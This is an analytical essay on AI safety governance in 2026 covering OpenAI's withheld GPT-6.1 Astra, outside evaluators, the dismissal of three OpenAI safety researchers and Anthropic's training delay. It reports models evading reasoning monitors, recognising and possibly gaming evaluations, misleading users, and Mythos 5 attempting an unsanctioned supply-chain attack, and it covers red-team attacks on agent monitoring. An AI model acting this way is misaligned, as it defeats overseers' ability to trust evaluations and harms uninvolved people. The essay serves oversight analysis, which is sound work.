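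The pattern suggests that OpenAI compares a new model with the last one and tolerates some decline, but not in both scope and reporting. GPT-6.1 Astra may also simply have been much worse, and without its results either explanation is possible.

Mowshowitz was less reassured than OpenAI by the similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. He argued that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a model that only matches its predecessor's score has probably got worse. That seems right as a general worry, though it is hard to say how much to discount the scores.

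OpenAI also did not wait for the model to become less dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement as well as "Critical" for hacking. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute reported that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network had strong defences, and its designers had not planted a route for an attacker to find.

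Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful attack cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier start than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

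Even with those caveats, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes both models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network. OpenAI was therefore selling a model that was better at hacking than the one Anthropic had kept from the public in April, though it had partly restricted those skills. Whether that is reasonable depends almost entirely on how well the restrictions hold. OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.2 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks had slipped during development, and said it had responded by adjusting what the model refuses.

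### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether OpenAI should release a model, but the company's leaders (the chief executive or someone he appoints) make the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that this committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with a safety concern, and Sam Altman left the committee at the same time.

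The committee is the only one of these bodies that can stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes. To do that, it has to learn of the problem before launch day and understand it well enough to contradict the people who built the model. Even the advisory group, which works on these questions inside the company, had little time before the GPT-4o launch.

Jain explained the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI has not disclosed what the advisory group recommended or whether the committee took part. Most likely the safety staff objected and the leaders agreed, so no one had to overrule anyone. That is a good outcome, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the leaders had wanted to release the model.

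The capability thresholds probably didn't force the decision either. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical and on sale, and the complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra were about how it behaved. The rule that fits best is OpenAI's promise, made after a GPT-4o update that flattered users, that deception or unreliability could block a launch. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of the company acting on that promise.

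### What it costs to withhold a model

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was taking in about $2 billion a month. It planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never announced an exact date, so the wait until GPT-6.2 Astra arrived was somewhere between 17 and 47 days. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised revenue by 5%, an invented figure, OpenAI gave up $100 million a month, or about $57 million to $157 million in total. Its revenue has probably grown since March, and if it had doubled, the loss would be up to about $310 million.

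That is a small sum for OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the cancellation raised or lowered that valuation by 0.1%, the change would be $1.25 billion, several times the lost sales.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI fairly little. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, so customers still had a new and very capable product, and the company could reuse the most expensive part of the cancelled model. Withholding GPT-6 Astra would have hurt OpenAI far more, since it was the first new generation in just over a year. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation, but a rival's launch matters less when a company has withheld only an upgrade.

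Holding the model back may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers, since senior safety staff were already leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more of the company's researchers would have left if it had not paused work in August. Releasing a model that had failed the safety team's tests could easily have led to more departures too.

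Anthropic's costs are harder to estimate. The $100 million of free usage was valued at list prices, so it presumably cost less to supply. The larger cost was the revenue Anthropic gave up by not selling Mythos Preview to the public between April and Fable's release, and the company hasn't published figures that would allow anyone to estimate it.

### Marketing, favouritism and use by staff

Saying that a product is too powerful to sell is good advertising, and critics of AI companies have been suspicious of such claims since 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. OpenAI published the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of harm. Mythos Preview gave critics another reason for suspicion. Its high price suggests that it was expensive to run, so limiting it to a small group of customers may have suited Anthropic for reasons unrelated to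 safety.

The AI Security Institute's tests confirmed the claims about Claude Mythos's abilities, though, and a company can restrict a model for good reasons and still benefit from the publicity. Marketing is a much less likely explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, because announcing that a model misleads its users is unlikely to attract customers.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. The Senate was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company deploying new models without outside safety checks. Another incident after an October launch would have strengthened the concerns behind both. Jain's explanation could still be true, but the timing suggests that the threat of legal and political trouble can make caution profitable, much as a larger share of the accident costs did in the two-firm game.

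The complaint that limited release favours large customers is stronger. Several of Anthropic's first partners are among the richest companies in the world, and a few compete with the smaller firms that had to wait. Anthropic argues that these companies maintain software that billions of people use, so a fix by one of them protects more people than a fix by a small business. Open-source developers also benefited somewhat because the Linux Foundation was one of the partners.

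That defence works for shared software such as browsers and operating systems, but it does little for a hospital or town council with its own badly configured network. Haigh noted that the institute's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The organisations most exposed to these models are often among those least likely to get early access. OpenAI's approach with GPT-6 Astra was fairer in this respect, because most paying customers could use the model to check and patch their code within days and needed approval only for the riskier functions. It still left out everyone on the free and cheapest plans.

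Restricting access also fails to protect the public from a model that misbehaves while an approved user is running it. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute discovered that models it was testing had acted against real people and organisations that had no part in the tests. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, attempted a supply-chain attack. The institute is about as careful a user as Anthropic could have chosen. According to Dunton, in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, it admitted that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner, and warned that capable agents can cause harm in internal research as well as through deliberate misuse of public models.

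The same applies to a developer's own employees, who can give a model wider access than most customers would. Jain told reporters that development has to be safe both inside the company and after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). But Jain also described the bar for models that reach users as particularly high, which implies a lower bar for models used only by staff.

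Developers have reasons to let some staff use a flawed model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company built new tests from failures that staff use had revealed in July. Researchers also generally need to run a model to repair it.

By September, OpenAI required its Astra models to pass an alignment test and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed that test and then failed the one for release, employees may have spent weeks working with a model that OpenAI considered too unreliable for customers. If it also failed the internal test, few employees should have had access to it. OpenAI has not disclosed which happened.

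## Outside evaluators and the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra unfit for release, but outsiders know how badly the model behaved only from the company's own account. Outside evaluators, which are independent of the developer and test its models or examine its safety practices, can offer a second opinion. That opinion is of little use if the company withholds important evidence or can stop the evaluator from publishing. Evaluators also rely on the company's staff to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and one of them said the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with an evaluator.

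### From three days with a model to a desk in the office

Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. In that time, an evaluator can run the tests it has prepared and read the answers, but it can't learn much about how the developer trained the model or what the model has been doing inside the company.

A longer visit lets an evaluator test the company's defences as well as its model. METR lists two such projects in 2026. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both projects found new weaknesses, which nobody could have found by testing the public models.

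Evaluators can also review a company's reasoning to check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, which they can't do with model tests alone. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report about the risk that the company's models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

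For a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

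Anthropic went further on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

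Amodei had promised this "employee-like access" in September and compared it to banking, where regulators place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its supervisors or remove them.

The evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears its architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR must also keep the team's work separate, even from its own researchers on other Anthropic projects.

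Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. A favourable review on those terms should reassure readers less, because they can't know whether Anthropic would have approved a damning one.

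### What METR found about Anthropic's pace

METR had started a separate review at Anthropic on 12 August to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can test for them. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data on training and computing power, looked at results from unreleased models, and interviewed employees.

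METR published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

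Employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but even if the figure were accurate, the company as a whole could be only twice as productive. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. A project would then take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of its original time, or about half.

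METR's access made some difference to the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with an earlier model, while METR calculated 1.9 times from benchmark scores because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The uncertainty is still large. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may overstate the real improvement, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its view several times during the review.

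Readers can't check much of this themselves. For this review, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR used a table to show which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

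Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is serious because faster rivals would add to the risk METR was studying, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument. The narrower redaction rules for the embedded team may not solve the problem, because Anthropic also regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets.

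METR nevertheless contradicted the company, writing that Anthropic's public Risk Report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The company had already promised its own analysis, so METR may not have caused the disclosure, but by then denying the acceleration would have been awkward.

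### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and funded by taxpayers, so it doesn't need the companies' money. It publishes reports under its own name, including unflattering ones like its account of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks. But it isn't a regulator and can't stop a launch. Customers were already using the model by the time the institute published its full figures on those attacks.

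The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. MeriTalk reported that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, adding to its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta was not among the five companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as covering government evaluations of models before public release and research on their abilities and security.

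Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the scheme as voluntary, so a company can presumably launch a model that CAISI objects to. CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, which shows that politics can influence a tester even when it is independent of the companies. CAISI's harshest published results concern DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that CAISI could test without an agreement.

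| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who controls publication | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's pace | METR's donors | METR, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public | None |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR's donors, with offices and equipment from Anthropic | METR, with redactions in narrow categories | None |
| AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The institute publishes its own reports | None |
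| CAISI | US taxpayers | Depends on terms agreed with each company | None under a voluntary scheme |

METR takes no payment from AI companies and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. However, it acknowledges that companies give it access to models and free usage, which it needs for much of its work. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could make that work much harder by withdrawing this support.

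A veto would give evaluators more influence over launches, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to pick lenient evaluators. It would probably have to come with a rule that someone other than the company chooses the evaluator.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an evaluation need to know how much the evaluator checked and how much it took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this.

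| Level | What the auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
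| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's later work at Anthropic seems to approach AAL-2 in depth of access, but the review of research speed addressed only one question. A full audit under the proposal would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would also include internal deployment and how the company makes safety decisions.

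An audit's findings would also lapse if, for example, the company changed the model's filters a week after the auditor approved it. Someone would then have to check the model again. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, each company hires an outside auditor of its choice.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also want disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. The paper's comparison with audits of company accounts is still fair, because investors don't let a company check its own books, and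 auditors routinely see confidential records without publishing them.

### Models that suspect a test

This access doesn't help much if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

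Suppose a model causes harm in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluator's runs, it will misbehave in only 4% × 5%, or 0.2%, of them. In 500 runs, the evaluator would expect one incident instead of 25, and would have a more than one-in-three chance of seeing none. More runs of the same test would bring the evaluator's estimate closer to 0.2%, not to the 5% rate in real tasks.

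A model can wonder whether it is in a test and then behave as it would have anyway, so the institute's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. A model might also behave worse in a test, as GPT-6 Astra may have done. An evaluator can't tell from good results alone whether or how suspecting a test changed a model's behaviour. In a March 2026 review of an earlier Claude model, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It still recommended investigating the model's awareness of tests more deeply, partly because it suspected that other similar behaviours had gone undetected.

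An embedded evaluator can partly avoid the problem by studying records of the model's ordinary work for staff, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Records of customers' use would be even more informative, but METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data.

Evaluators can often detect a model's suspicions only because they can read its chain of thought. If models start to reason in a form that people can't follow, or learn to leave their suspicions out, evaluators will lose this warning sign. Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, had spent months raising concerns about this risk.

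### Why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers

In early October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three prominent safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak worked on the company's safety team, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on alignment. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI let the evaluators work in its offices for six days for that investigation.

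OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals on 9 October. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but did not describe the rest.

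The researchers had given their own account the day before. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints a post in which Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that OpenAI gave him no examples and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

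Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why".

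Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but it didn't necessarily allow him to share everything METR wanted to know. Balesni may have removed what he thought was sensitive but left in something OpenAI considered sensitive. OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose criticism had become inconvenient. It has not published the evidence that would decide between these explanations.

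OpenAI's history makes outsiders less willing to give it the benefit of the doubt. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that the company dismissed two Superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reported that most outsiders who discussed the 2026 dismissals believed the researchers, though he allowed that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself.

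### Confidentiality and the fear of speaking

OpenAI has good reason to control what its staff share. Details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and training methods could help a less careful developer catch up. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive. An employee who sends METR a file therefore relies on its security as well as its discretion, and a single employee's judgement about what to share is a weak safeguard for such secrets.

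But a vague rule can discourage conversations that the company permits. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in shares if fired, and thinks that talking frankly with an evaluator carries a 1% chance of being fired. The expected cost to the employee is $20,000, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Many people would keep quiet, and evaluators would not know what they had missed.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that agreeing is easy, and he thought clear rules for staff would be an important early test.

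OpenAI's later conduct toward evaluators is fairly encouraging. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. On 22 October METR published the results of its attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring, although much of that work may have happened before the dismissals. In November OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside groups. It is much harder to find out whether OpenAI's staff now speak less freely to those groups, since people who are afraid to talk rarely say so in public.

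OpenAI could reduce the doubt without publishing any secrets by letting an independent investigator see the evidence against the three researchers, hear their replies and publish only a conclusion. METR's report on Anthropic required the same sort of trust from readers, but at least Anthropic hadn't written it.

### What staff can do when they object

An employee who objects to a decision would normally raise the objection inside the company first. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation. Such a system works best when someone has broken a written rule. An employee who thinks the rule itself is reckless may have no breach to report, and anonymity offers little protection when only four or five people know the facts.

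The board can overrule the chief executive. The three OpenAI researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee only after they had lost their jobs. Aschenbrenner's account suggests that going to the board earlier may not protect employees either. Formal investigations can also be risky for witnesses. When OpenAI investigated Altman's conduct after his removal and return in November 2023, employees had no way to give investigators information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites.

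Embedded evaluators could give employees another way to raise complaints. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow staff to be interviewed without a manager present. Evaluators can publish a concern without naming its source, but they can't reinstate an employee who has been dismissed.

California and the European Union give legal protection to people who make some kinds of reports about AI to a regulator. The protection depends on what the law covers, and a company can take a large risk without breaking any law. Someone who contacts a regulator may also have to prove later that they were dismissed in retaliation, which is difficult if the company never put its reasons in writing.

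A researcher who resigns can no longer be dismissed, but gives up influence and access to new evidence, usually still owes the company confidentiality, and may lose a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit publicly in early September 2026, saying he didn't want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown later that month, but there is no sign that Coxon's departure prompted it.

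A public letter lets people object and keep their jobs, and signing is safer when many others do too. By Wang's count, 1,386 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, perhaps 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. No company could easily fire that many researchers, and Amodei's signature made it awkward for Anthropic, at least, to punish anyone else for signing. Signing was also safer because the statement asked for government action and revealed no secrets.

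Letters are most effective when their signers can credibly threaten to leave. In November 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and he was soon back in charge. Several of the company's most safety-minded employees, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed it.

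## Anthropic's delayed training run and the owners it answers to

Employees can press a company to slow down, but executives decide, and directors and owners can replace the executives. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then.

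Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the company was acting in advance, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that in its previous pause, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in response to two incidents in late July, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5.

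### What stopped and what carried on

Press accounts disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. The Associated Press report on WPXI described a delay to training, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a paused release in the headline and a training delay in the text. Amodei settled the question in an essay quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. He wrote that "we recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until the company could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. The pause pushed back some launches. Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

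Anthropic paused general releases, but the six weeks apply only to pre-training. The release pause depends on the classifiers and has no fixed length.

Much of Anthropic's work has continued despite the delay. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and smaller research projects are still under way, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning, since it has postponed only the first stage of training a new one.

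Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that train and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are roughly 2% of its staff, though probably a much larger share of those who build models.

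Some of the work is ordinary computer security. Mathur says Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Before adopting a major new training method, it also now checks whether the method would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

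### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody may use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt once the company clears the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. It delays this process by less than the full length of the wait, because researchers can still use the previous model. Suppose a new model would make their work 25% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 2.8 days. If the new model would double their speed, the wait sets them back seven days. For a 90-day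 wait, the delays are 18 and 45 days, respectively.

The rule therefore has the most effect when a model is much better than the last one, which is when caution is most useful. It also gives staff two weeks to study a model before it influences its successor. That is much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, but it's short for finding a fault that appears only after weeks of ordinary use.

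### What six weeks cost, and what the shares did

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, the company now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made then in 12. The delay should set Anthropic back by less than that, since only part of its research has stopped.

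Anthropic can afford a delay of this size. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the prospectus for the share sale, Mowshowitz reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The sale then raised another $81 billion.

A long pause would be harder to pay for. Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The company can use idle training chips to serve customers, but it has to pay for them either way, so it needs to keep growing.

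Investors bought the shares at $83 in the public offering. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading but had since fallen to around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reported. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, adding roughly $200 billion to the company's value.

The delay doesn't explain all of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of Anthropic, points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the price is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down.

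### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Shareholders could not have stopped the delay anyway. Anthropic has three arrangements that limit their influence.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal purpose besides profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists what its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty helps directors defend a costly safety decision but doesn't oblige them to make one, because a director who believes humanity is better off with Anthropic in the lead can use the same duty to justify speed. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, only stockholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so the duty gives no remedy to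 others harmed by a rushed model.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors through a single share that pays no dividends and has no expiry date. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors, as loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

The trust has indirect power over Anthropic. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they also can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. It can do so where the Responsible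 Scaling Policy requires its approval, but Anthropic has rewritten that policy before.

Slowness in filling its board seats can weaken the trust further, because it can lose its majority. In early October 2026, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, whom the trust is meant to supervise, could break a tie.

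The trust also had a vacancy later that month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees in office: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, which seems fair. The trustees would notice misconduct or a financial scandal, but they would need good advice to judge whether a classifier is strong enough.

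The seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. If most of them can't agree, its votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the share. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they keep their say over the share when they do.

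| Arrangement | What it controls | What it can't do | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | What directors have to weigh | Make them choose safety over profit | Normally by a vote of the board, then of stockholders |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills most seats on the board | Run the company or dismiss the chief executive directly | Founders and employees together may be able to overrule it |
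| Founders' share | 50.1% of votes on most other matters | Choose the trust's directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |

The founders and the trust can block each other to some extent. For example, the founders have enough votes to approve dropping the company's public benefit status, but the board would normally have to propose the change, and the trust elects most of the board.

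It is less clear how secure the trust itself is. Before the listing, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required its consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. The trust's governing agreement is not public, and loops suspected that it contained another way to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees vote on such matters through special shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. They therefore gain less personally from voting for faster growth, although they would still want their employer to do well.

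These arrangements protect Anthropic's safety decisions from outside investors much better than from its own founders. Each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, so the rise on 30 November added around $3.5 billion to each holding on paper. If the founders decided in January to start the training run with the security work half finished, public shareholders could do nothing about it. The trust could replace directors, but probably not before the run had started.

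### OpenAI's foundation and the board that lost

OpenAI's history shows why legal power over a chief executive may not be enough. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The non-profit's board kept control and owed its duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public almost no details. Helen Toner, one of the four, said months later that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

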